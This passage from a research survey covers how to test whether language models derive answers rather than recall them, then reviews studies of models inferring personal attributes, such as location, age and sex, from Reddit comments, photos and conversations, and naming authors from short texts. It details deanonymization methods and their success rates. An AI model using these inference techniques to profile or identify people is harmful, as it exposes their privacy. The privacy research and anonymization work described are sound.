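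Real and invented questions should be paired because they have to be equally hard. Tighidet and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark used different questions for its real and invented documents, which alone could explain the gap in its results.

A model can still guess invented facts. If a tester invents a female nurse and a male construction worker, a model can get both genders right from the occupations alone. Assigning the invented people's attributes at random avoids this, but the tester must then write evidence to fit combinations that may seem odd.

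### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another approach is to keep the material familiar and change the rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with eleven tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. They also asked models to run programs in an imaginary version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and to judge whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting places. The correct answer usually differs from the familiar one, so a tester can recognize when a model has applied the usual rules, for example by answering 89 to the base-9 problem.

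A model might also fail because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task to check only whether the model understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, which were among the leading models of 2023, on ordinary tasks and on versions with changed rules. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

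We can't infer much about current models from the size of that drop, but the design is still useful. If a model gets the right answer under an unusual rule, it probably worked it out. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't work it out, since base 9 may be harder for a model that has mostly seen base 10, as it is for people. The main difficulty with the design is making both versions equally hard. The rules also may not be new to the model. Programmers use base 8 and base 16, and there is a chess variant in which the pieces start in different places. Wu and colleagues explicitly did not claim that their rules were missing from the training data. Now that the test is public, a developer could also generate as much practice in base 9 as it likes.

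### Fresh variants and new combinations

Later benchmarks tend to change the details of a problem rather than its rules. *GSM-Symbolic*, which inspired the design of *MemoReason*, turns 100 math problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A tester can then generate a new set of questions for every model. The same idea works for images. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built software that chooses sites in a city and collects street-level photographs of them. They plan to rerun it on newly taken photographs to avoid contamination.

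Once the templates exist, new questions take almost no work to write. But a model that can't recall the answer to a question with new numbers may still recall the method. If it has trained on thousands of problems from one template, it just has to put the numbers in the right places. Its correct answers may be enough to show that it can do arithmetic, but they are poor evidence that it can find a chain of reasoning by itself.

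New combinations go further. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues start with a list of language skills, such as using a metaphor, and a list of topics, such as gardening. The tester picks *k* skills and one topic at random and asks for a short text that uses them all. With *N* skills and *T* topics, the number of possible requests is

*T* × *N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!).

For 100 skills and 100 topics, that is 495,000 requests with two skills and about 7.5 billion with five. This is not enough by itself to rule out memorized examples, because a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. What matters is how few of those passages happen to contain the right combination. Suppose that each skill appears in one passage in 100 and each topic in one in 1,000, all independently. The expected number of passages with a given combination is then

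3 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻³ × (10⁻²)ᵏ.

That gives 30,000 passages for two skills, three for four skills and 0.03 for five. A model that can handle most combinations of five skills must therefore be combining skills it learned separately.

Writers who use irony often exaggerate too, so some combinations of skills are much more common than they would be if skills were independent. The argument also applies to the set of requests as a whole, so it can't show that any particular request was new. And since a text about gardening has no single correct answer, the test shows flexible use of skills rather than the derivation of an answer. But the same arithmetic also applies to evidence. If a tester chooses five clues about an invented person at random from a long list, any existing document is very unlikely to contain all five.

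### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Instead of tailoring the questions to a model, researchers can control what the model has read by training it only on text from before a chosen date. They call such models "vintage" when the date is long ago. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913. Other vintage models cover nineteenth-century Polish and classical Chinese. Economists use families of models with a new cutoff every year, such as ChronoGPT, so that a model making a forecast can't have read about the outcome.

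Vintage models can be tested on inferences whose answers any modern model would already have read. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The step is tiny, but talkie could hardly have memorized it from text written by 1930.

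Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that the United Nations existed. Such facts can get in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the library had dated by the year their series began.

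Teaching a vintage model to chat can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude to hold practice conversations with talkie and judge its answers. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed practice answers to contain only words from a historical source or a short list of function words.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain historical events and give the year of each. TypewriterLM got at most 0.1% of the events after 1913 fully right. But even its best version got only 6.2% of the earlier events right, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak model that fails to produce facts it learned in training. The result for talkie is more convincing, because talkie got 34.5% of events before its cutoff right and almost none after it.

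The main drawback of this approach is that vintage models are weak. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 77.4%. Vintage models have less text to learn from, and much of it contains scanning errors. Questions in modern English also put them at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some commonsense questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM improved from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A frontier model might therefore be able to derive something that a vintage model can't, even from the same facts.

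### What a good guesser would score

Researchers can also use models with a fixed cutoff to find out how well guessing can do. To test whether modern models remember past economic growth, Arunkumar and colleagues gave them only a calendar quarter and asked whether US growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5.

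A version of ChronoGPT trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known any of the answers. With only about 50 quarters, some of that score may be luck. The paper's headline figure of 0.64 for models without knowledge of the outcome is this model's score on all quarters since 2000, including earlier ones it could have read about. On another question, whether the central bank had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, a different family of models without access to the outcomes scored 0.79 on 31 items. Arunkumar and colleagues don't know how. A tester who compared a modern model's score with 0.5 could easily mistake such guesses for knowledge.

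This is the same problem that Jayaraman and Evans found in privacy attacks that fill in a missing field in someone's record. Statisticians have long filled such gaps without access to the attacked model, which they call imputation. They look at the fields they know, *v*, and choose the most probable value of the missing field:

guess = the value *t* with the highest Pr(*t* | *v*).

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the census data, race had seven possible values, and the most accurate attack inferred it correctly 83% of the time. The table compares this attack with three baselines, and the last column shows the share of each baseline's errors that the attack would eliminate.

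| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Gain | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among seven values at random | 14% | 69 points | 80% |
| Always naming the most common value | 78% | 5 points | 23% |
| Imputation from the other fields | 82% | 1 point | 6% |

How well someone can guess also depends on what they already know. With only 50 hospital records to learn from, imputation did no better than picking patients at random, and the attack that used the model's internals was about twice as accurate. With 5,000 records, 64% of the attack's top 100 picks were right, compared with 62% of imputation's. The attack's large advantage over imputation therefore almost disappears when the attacker already has plenty of data.

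A test of inference should measure how much the evidence improves on what the model could guess without it. The model's own guess may not be very good, so it is safer to calculate a simple statistical guess as well and use the better of the two as the baseline.

### Removing, swapping and thinning out the evidence

A tester who removes the evidence to measure the floor must still require the model to answer, because refusals would make the floor too low. Zhang and Wang found that models declined to name the building in a photograph in 43.6% of responses when they were allowed to decline, but in only 1.6% when the format required an answer. Models are probably even more likely to decline without a photograph.

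It often helps to remove only part of the evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues removed the document but kept the date, which showed how much the date alone gave away. Similarly, authorship tests can keep only the topic words, and photo-location tests can use blank images.

A tester can also swap the evidence for someone else's. Suppose the commenter from Melbourne had complained about snowplows instead of hook turns. A model that still answered "Melbourne" would have to be using something else in the prompt, such as the username. Swapping shows whether the answer depends on the evidence, but it is a poor way to measure the floor, because false evidence pushes the model away from the right answer and it may do worse than it would by guessing.

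Removing clues from a text shows which ones matter. The tester could change "waiting for a hook turn" to "waiting to turn" and keep the rest of the comment the same. If the model still answers correctly, the hook turn was not the reason, even if its chain of thought gives it as the reason. In longer texts, removing one clue may make no difference because another is enough by itself. The tester then has to remove several together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of clues.

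### Scoring the result

The simplest score is the gain over the floor, *A* − *F*, where *A* is the accuracy with the evidence and *F* the accuracy without it. A gain of 10 points means more when the floor is 85% than when it is 20%, because there is less left to gain. Dividing by the remaining errors corrects for this:

*d* = (*A* − *F*) / (1 − *F*).

An accuracy of 72% with a floor of 50% gives 0.22 / 0.50, or 44%, which is the share of derived answers in the earlier formula for accuracy. That formula treated recall and guessing separately, but the floor combines them, because a model tested without the evidence can do either. The floor does not include recall that the evidence itself triggers. A model trained on the forum comment and its author's profile might recall the city only when it sees the comment again, and the tester would count that answer as derived. Testers therefore still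 need to exclude recall even when they measure the floor.

Accuracy also treats all correct answers alike, although some are much harder to guess than others. Information gain takes this into account. For each question, it compares the probability that the model gives to the correct answer with and without the evidence:

information gain = log₂( *p*(answer given evidence) / *p*(answer) ).

The result is in bits, and each bit means that the evidence doubled the probability. Here are three invented examples.

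| Correct answer | Probability without evidence | Probability with evidence | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.80 | 6.3 bits |
| Lives in the United States | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.7 bits |
| Is a woman | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.0 bits |

The model ends up assigning the same probability to the first two answers, but the evidence about Melbourne raises that probability far more. In the third case, the evidence lowers the probability of the correct answer. The formula resembles the one for memorization in bits, except that it compares one model under two conditions instead of two models.

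With a closed model, a tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the correct answer never appears without the evidence, the formula divides by zero. A common fix is to add half a success and one attempt, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. With this fix, the gain for rare answers depends heavily on the number of attempts, so the tester should report that number. A model can also get a high score by starting with a bad guess. If it gives Melbourne a probability of one in a million without the evidence, almost any clue will look informative. This is another reason to compare the model with a statistical guess.

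Yes-or-no questions need a different score, because a model that always says yes will accept every true claim. Zhang and Wang showed models a street photograph with the name of a place and asked whether the photograph came from within 150 meters of it. The hit rate is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that it accepts. Sensitivity, written *d′*, combines them:

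*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A model that answers yes equally often to true and false claims has a *d′* of 0. The table uses Zhang and Wang's rates for two of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *z* of hit rate | *z* of false-alarm rate | *d′* |
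|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.796 | 0.282 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | −0.070 | −1.122 | 1.05 |

Haiku accepted far more of the true claims than Opus, but it also accepted most of the false ones. Opus was about twice as good at telling true claims from false ones, but it missed many true claims because it was much more cautious. Zhang and Wang instead use Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to show that a higher hit rate doesn't imply better discrimination, which is a poor example because Gemini had both the higher hit rate and the higher *d′*.

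The score assumes that the model's impressions of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It also becomes infinite if a rate is 0% or 100%, so Zhang and Wang apply the same correction, adding half a success and one attempt when calculating each rate.

### A checklist for published tests

- Did the items first appear after the release of the exact model version, or did the testers exclude recall in some other way? Does this also hold for any models that graded the answers?
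- Could the model search the web, and if so, did the testers check what it found?
- Did they ask the same questions without the evidence, and require an answer?
- Is the baseline the best available guess, or only one divided by the number of options?
- Do the answers change when the testers swap the evidence or remove the clues that supposedly matter?
- For yes-or-no questions, do they report false alarms as well as hits?
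- How many independent people, documents or places does the test include? Twelve questions about one article are not twelve independent tests. When Zhang and Wang allowed for several responses coming from the same site, some of their standard errors grew by up to 80%.
- Did the testers decide in advance what would count as success? Zhang and Wang did, and had to call their overall result inconclusive when it met only one of their two criteria.

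## Testing inference of personal attributes from text

Most tests of whether a model can infer personal details from text follow the design that Staab and colleagues published in 2023. They applied the idea behind the hook-turn example to real Reddit users. Later tests have copied the study's prompt and some of its weaknesses.

### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, all from 381 forums where people were likely to give away personal details. To protect the users' privacy, they labeled the profiles themselves instead of hiring annotators. They recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth.

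The labelers gave each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to infer. In one of their examples, a commenter mentions watching the 1969 moon landing at age six, and inferring the commenter's current age has difficulty level 2. It becomes level 3 if the commenter mentions being in first grade instead, because the reader then has to know how old first graders are. For levels 4 and 5, the labelers could use a search engine. Most answers were easy to infer, with 74% at levels 1 and 2 and 8% at levels 4 and 5. Staab and colleagues dropped the answers with low certainty ratings, which left 1,066.

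Each model then received all of a user's comments with their dates. The prompt told the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, reason step by step, and then give three guesses for each attribute, most likely first. An age counted as correct if it was within five years. For places and occupations, GPT-4 judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing, and a person checked the cases that still didn't match. "Ohio" did not count as correct for someone from Cleveland.

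GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had a top-1 accuracy of 66% in its largest version and 51% in its smallest. All of these models are from 2023.

Labeling took the researchers 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 did the same job in 27.5 minutes for about $20, so they describe it as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure depends on running eight requests at once. With one request at a time, GPT-4 would have been roughly 30 times faster than a person.

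The comments were old and public, so the models may have been trained on them. To check for memorization, Staab and colleagues split the 720 comments that were long enough, gave the models the first part of each, and tested whether they could reproduce the rest. The only close matches were text such as well-known jokes and web addresses. This is reassuring, but the check covered only an eighth of the comments, and the researchers couldn't run it on Anthropic's models.

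### How much of the score is guessing

The overall accuracy combines very different questions. The table shows GPT-4's results for each attribute, with the number of answers scored.

| Attribute | Answers scored | Possible answers | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 2 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | open | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | open | 78.3% |
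| Education | 115 | 6 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | open | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | open | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 5 | 62.5% |

Sex accounts for more than a quarter of the questions, and without it GPT-4's accuracy falls to about 81%. Guessing raises the top-3 score even more. A model that lists both sexes always includes the right one, and three random guesses at relationship status include the right answer 75% of the time. Someone who picked at random from the lists without reading the comments would get a top-3 accuracy of about 45% and a top-1 accuracy of about 20%, even if they got every open question wrong. Always naming the most common value would probably score higher.

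GPT-4 is also good at guessing one personal attribute from others. In a separate experiment, Staab and colleagues gave it a few fields from US census records and asked for a missing one. For place of birth, income and sex, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 records. A model that has worked out someone's occupation from their comments can therefore guess their income from the statistical relationship between the two, as in imputation.

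Information gain, measured in bits, shows the difference between attributes most clearly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about both sex and city of residence. Assume that half the users are women, that users are spread evenly over 100 cities, and that the model's wrong city guesses are spread evenly over the other cities.

| | Sex | City |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer without the text | 0.50 | 0.01 |
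| Gain when the model is right | log₂(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.68 bits | log₂(0.80 / 0.01) = 6.32 bits |
| Gain when the model is wrong | log₂(0.20 / 0.50) = −1.32 bits | log₂(0.00202 / 0.01) = −2.31 bits |
| Average gain | 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits | 0.8 × 6.32 − 0.2 × 2.31 = 4.60 bits |

The 0.00202 is the remaining 20% divided among 99 cities. At the same accuracy, the model's answers carry about 16 times as much information about city as about sex. GPT-4 was actually more accurate on sex than on location, but under the same assumptions its answers about location would still carry about six times as much information. Real users are not spread evenly across cities. If a fifth of them lived in London, a correct answer of "London" would carry only 2 bits of information.

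### Agreement and truth

The labelers based their answers on the same comments that the models were given. If a woman writes mostly about motorcycles, a labeler and a model may both classify her as a man, and the test will count the model's mistake as a correct answer.

In the study by Staab and colleagues, the labelers could see which forum each comment came from, but the models could not. The labelers needed the forum's name, such as that of a Houston forum, for 51 answers, and GPT-4 still got many of these right from the text. A second person labeled about a quarter of the data. Where both labelers were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 answers, and GPT-4 was right on 92.7% of those. But two readers can share a stereotype, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right about the user.

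Labels that don't come from reading the text are better. Staab and colleagues used such labels in a smaller test, with data from PAN, a yearly text forensics competition that provided 100 tweets per author and the author's gender. GPT-4 identified the gender of 90% of 1,900 authors correctly, while the best system in the 2018 competition, which had trained on such tweets, got 82%. The comparison is inexact because the researchers didn't have the competition's final test set. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and GPT-4 made about 80% fewer errors than that.

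Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used PANDORA, a set of real Reddit users whose age and sex come from tags they chose to show beside their usernames. They filtered out comments that directly disclosed the answer. Staab and colleagues' method, run with OpenAI's GPT-4o, still scored 92.1% on age and sex together. Some users may lie in their tags, but the tags don't depend on a labeler's impression. This is the best evidence so far that the high scores on Reddit are not due only to prejudices that models and labelers share, although it covers only two of the eight attributes.

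Another way to test inferences is to ask the people they describe. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, had 15 Japanese ChatGPT users ask GPT-5.2 for a profile of themselves based on their conversations. The users rated about 72% of its inferences 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy, but only 45% of those about family composition. The model never declined to describe a user's personality, but declined to infer place of origin for almost half of them. People readily accept vague descriptions of their own character, so their ratings of concrete facts are more informative, though with only 15 people even these are a rough indication.

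### Replacing real people with simulated ones

Staab and colleagues withheld their Reddit data, so other researchers needed a substitute. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a simulated forum. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight attributes and a likely writing style. Copies of the model, each playing one of these people, then wrote 7,823 comments across 103 threads. Each copy had instructions to reflect its profile strongly without stating any attribute outright.

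GPT-4 tagged the attributes that a reader could infer from each comment, and a person reviewed the tags. The researchers knew the true profiles, so they could check the human answers against them. Only 83% matched, and the researchers kept just those 1,110 answers.

SynthPAI keeps a question only if a human reader answered it correctly. This removes wrong labels, but it also makes the test easier. Some real people don't fit the impression their writing gives, and the filter leaves few such cases in the dataset. GPT-4 scored 76% on the remaining questions. If it had also faced the 17% that the human got wrong, its score could have been between about 63% and 80%, depending on how many of those it answered correctly.

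A bigger concern is that the comments may reflect GPT-4's stereotypes. GPT-4 wrote them in the roles of people such as a taxi driver or a divorced accountant. When it then guesses the occupation, it may just be recognizing the stereotypes it used to write the comments. Real taxi drivers' comments may contain fewer clues, or different ones.

Yukhymenko and colleagues defend the dataset by comparing it with the Reddit results. They tested 18 models, which were about 10 percentage points less accurate than on Reddit but ranked in the same order. GPT-4's accuracy on each attribute was within 12.5 points of its accuracy on Reddit. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to real users sometimes stating their age or location outright. The drop was similar for GPT-4 and other companies' models. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had no large advantage in reading comments it had written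 itself, since such an advantage should have made its score fall less. It doesn't rule out stereotypes shared by all the models, which learned from much the same text.

They also asked 40 people to tell SynthPAI comments from real ones, and the participants were right only 51.9% of the time. The participants called about 81% of all the comments human, but even after correcting for this bias, they could barely tell the two kinds apart (*d′* is about 0.14). The comments evidently look real, but they may not contain as much information about their authors as real comments do. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that SynthPAI's users have posted less than real Reddit users, and that their posts are much shorter.

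### What newer models score

Nobody has published a clean comparison between the 2023 results and those of current models. Outsiders can't run new models on the original Reddit data. They can use SynthPAI, but it and its answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

Khan and colleagues got 88.7% on SynthPAI using GPT-4o with Staab and colleagues' method. This can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 76%, because the questions and scoring were different. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 answers, and accepted an age range that included the right age or a location that was correct only at a coarser level.

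Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on 240 simulated conversations about mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, whose profiles came from a US health survey and who were supposed to keep their personal information private. GPT-5.4 then made three guesses at each of 21 attributes. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of the three was right 94.3% of the time.

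These figures cover only the attributes GPT-5.4 tried to infer, which were 43% of the total. Across all attributes, its first guesses recovered 33% of a profile. Many conversations probably contained no clue to someone's income or region, so this is not a poor result. But a model can raise its score on the attributes it tries by answering only when it is confident, so a tester needs both figures. The top-3 score has the same problem as in the Reddit test. One attribute was a distress scale with three levels, so three guesses are bound to include the right one, as the researchers point out. GPT-5.4's first guess at the level was right 64.8% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing, since the researchers had drawn equal numbers of people from each level.

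They also compared the simulated users with transcripts of real counseling sessions. GPT-5.4 tried to infer about nine attributes per conversation in both, but the mix of attributes differed. It inferred how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, and the person's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. Matching the total amount of personal information therefore doesn't make a simulation realistic.

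*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a different role, as assistants that might reveal private information about their users. The assistant has signs of a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, in its memory and has to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. Another model reads only the message and the reply and tries to guess the attribute. The researchers then repeat the test with the sensitive records removed from the assistant's memory, and subtract this second rate of correct guesses from the first so that lucky guesses don't count towards the score.

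When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. Given three guesses, the reader could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. A case counts if any of five replies gives the attribute away, so the rate for a single reply is probably lower. Some of the clues nearly state the answer. For example, a reply counts as naming diabetes only if it uses a word from a short list, so a reply that mentions carrying insulin counts as a clue.

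### Photographs and agents

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, extended the test to photographs that people post online. They chose images whose clues came from something other than a picture of a person. More capable models were more accurate. The labels came from human annotators, so this test too may partly measure agreement with annotators. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) has models look for connections among many photographs belonging to one person, on the grounds that a collection can reveal things that no single image does, such as a health condition.

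Other researchers have built agents that work through a person's posts in several steps, but these don't necessarily do better than a single prompt. Khan and colleagues compared their own system and AutoProfiler, the agent system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, with the single prompt from 2023, using GPT-4o for all three. On the 143 PANDORA users for whom all three gave usable answers, the single prompt scored 94.8%, their system 85.3% and AutoProfiler 82.2%. AutoProfiler also failed to finish for almost a third of all 208 users, mostly those with long histories. Newer models may run such agents better.

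Khan and colleagues' system also records which posts led to each answer. It typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. Removing these lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, so the cited posts did matter to the answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the cited posts, it got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% for random posts. But half the questions were about sex, and flipping a coin on those alone would give about 25% overall. The model must often have declined to answer when given random posts, which makes the cited posts look more informative than they were.

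An agent that can search the web may find the user's profile on another site and copy their age and employer from there. In that case, the agent has inferred who the person is, which is a separate task, and looked up those attributes.

### Rewriting the text as a reverse test

A tester can also remove clues from a text and measure how much a model can still infer. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced names, places, dates, ages and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The effect depended strongly on how hard the question was. These figures cover the five attributes that the tool could remove.

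| Difficulty | Original text | After anonymization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

At level 1, users often come close to stating the answer, and the tool removes much of what they say. At level 3, the clue may be dialect, such as Singaporean slang, which the tool leaves in place. Level 4 questions often depend on looking up one name, such as that of a local event, so removing the name works well. There were few level 5 questions. Anonymization therefore also shows which of the original questions required little inference. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthPAI, and GPT-4 still got about half the locations right after anonymization.

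The floor matters here too, because no rewriting can stop a model from guessing. If *A* is the accuracy on the original text, *A′* the accuracy on the rewritten text and *F* the floor, the share of the inference that survives is

(*A′* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*).

Suppose that rewriting the text lowers accuracy on sex from 90% to 60%. The model keeps two thirds of its accuracy, but its margin above a 50% floor falls from 40 percentage points to 10, so only a quarter of the inference remains.

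In newer anonymizers, one language model rewrites the text, another tries to infer personal attributes from it, and the first uses the result to revise its work. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes this as the prevailing method, but warns that small models running on a user's own computer can ruin the text. Deleting all the text would protect privacy, so a test also has to measure whether the rewritten text keeps its meaning. *GRASP* (2026) scores both privacy and meaning when it trains a small model to anonymize. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that masks a transcript until the attacking model infers nothing more, then restores as much useful detail as it can.

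A rewrite that defeats one attacker may fail against a better one. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still builds its attack on Staab and colleagues' 2023 template. Success against that template is weak evidence that a rewrite would also defeat a current model given more time to reason, or an agent with a search engine.

### Whether people can foresee these inferences

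Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to predict what a model could infer from short texts and then to prevent those inferences. Each participant saw four of 32 comments from SynthPAI and rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight attributes. Participants recognized the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) give a longer account in an earlier version of the study.

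A second score also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, which the researchers describe as 45% better than the 0.40 expected by chance. But that baseline includes neutral ratings, which always count as wrong. Someone who answered "unlikely" to everything would score 0.50, so the participants' real advantage was small.

The study also assumed that each comment revealed only one attribute. One comment begins "Turning 30 was chill for me" and goes on to mention driving people around. The expected answer was occupation, because the writer was a taxi driver. The study would have marked participants wrong for thinking a model could infer the writer's age, although the comment practically states it. Age was the most common answer marked wrong for the occupation comments, and some of those answers were probably right.

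The participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details but isn't designed to prevent inference, succeeded on 24% or 12% of the comments where it found something to remove, depending on the setting.

Rewrites failed to prevent the inference when they left the crucial clue in place. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the building's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. One participant prevented the inference by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, and leaving out the ornateness.

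The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites to see which strategies worked. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general. These rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. In the whole study, most attempts failed, even though the participants knew which attribute they had to hide.

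## Testing whether a model can name the author of a text

A model that infers a writer's city or occupation narrows down who the writer might be. Naming the writer takes far more information (about 33 bits to pick out one of eight billion people), yet current models can sometimes do it from a single paragraph.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, could identify her writing. She described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She pasted in 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television comedy and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also named her as the author of a progress report on a child's schoolwork, a film review, about 500 words of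 a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

Claude could not have memorized who wrote these drafts, because they were unpublished. To make sure her account wasn't revealing her identity, Piper switched off the chat's memory, had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer and tried the developer interface (API). Account settings can also affect the answer. One reader's settings contained a list of favorite writers, and Claude kept naming people on it. Once the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time.

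The main weakness of the test is that it included few texts by other people. With permission, Piper tried some messages by a friend who publishes very little. Claude didn't name the friend, but named Piper and another member of the same chat group. So Claude sometimes names Piper when she isn't the author, and a tester would need to know how often this happens before deciding how much weight to give its correct answers. Another reader suggested that Claude had learned from earlier conversations that Piper likes to ask models this question. This is hard to rule out because her prompt for the film review described "a series of tests" of exactly this kind.

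### Style or topic

Claude might recognize Piper's style, or it might recognize a community from the topic and vocabulary and then name the best-known member who writes about such things. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer in the rationalist community (a network of bloggers interested in reasoning and AI), began to suspect the second explanation after asking Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses about who wrote each of five of his recent posts. It put him first every time, but the other 20 guesses were all rationalists or people close to them, often with styles very different from his.

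Sotala saw two possible explanations. Claude may have identified the community first and used the subject matter to choose among its members, or it may have recognized him at once and then filled the list with people similar to him. Both would produce the same list, so the list doesn't show which is right. Another Finnish rationalist told Sotala that Claude keeps attributing his writing to Sotala, which suggests that Claude uses Sotala as a default. A British writer replied that Claude had identified him from a text about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had almost never written about, and that nobody would think of him first when picturing a typical British rationalist.

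If a model has never seen a text, it has to infer who wrote it, whether by recognizing the style or by guessing a community's best-known writer. Guessing this way can expose only a few prominent people, but recognizing style could expose anyone whose writing the model has read. Telling the two methods apart requires testing the model on many texts by many people who write about the same things.

### One text and no list of candidates

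Desai and colleagues ran a test on that scale in late 2026. They gave each model a single text, with no web search, other tools, writing samples or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. The model had to list its evidence with quotations, name one person and state its confidence. The models rarely refused through the API, but how often they refuse depends heavily on the interface.

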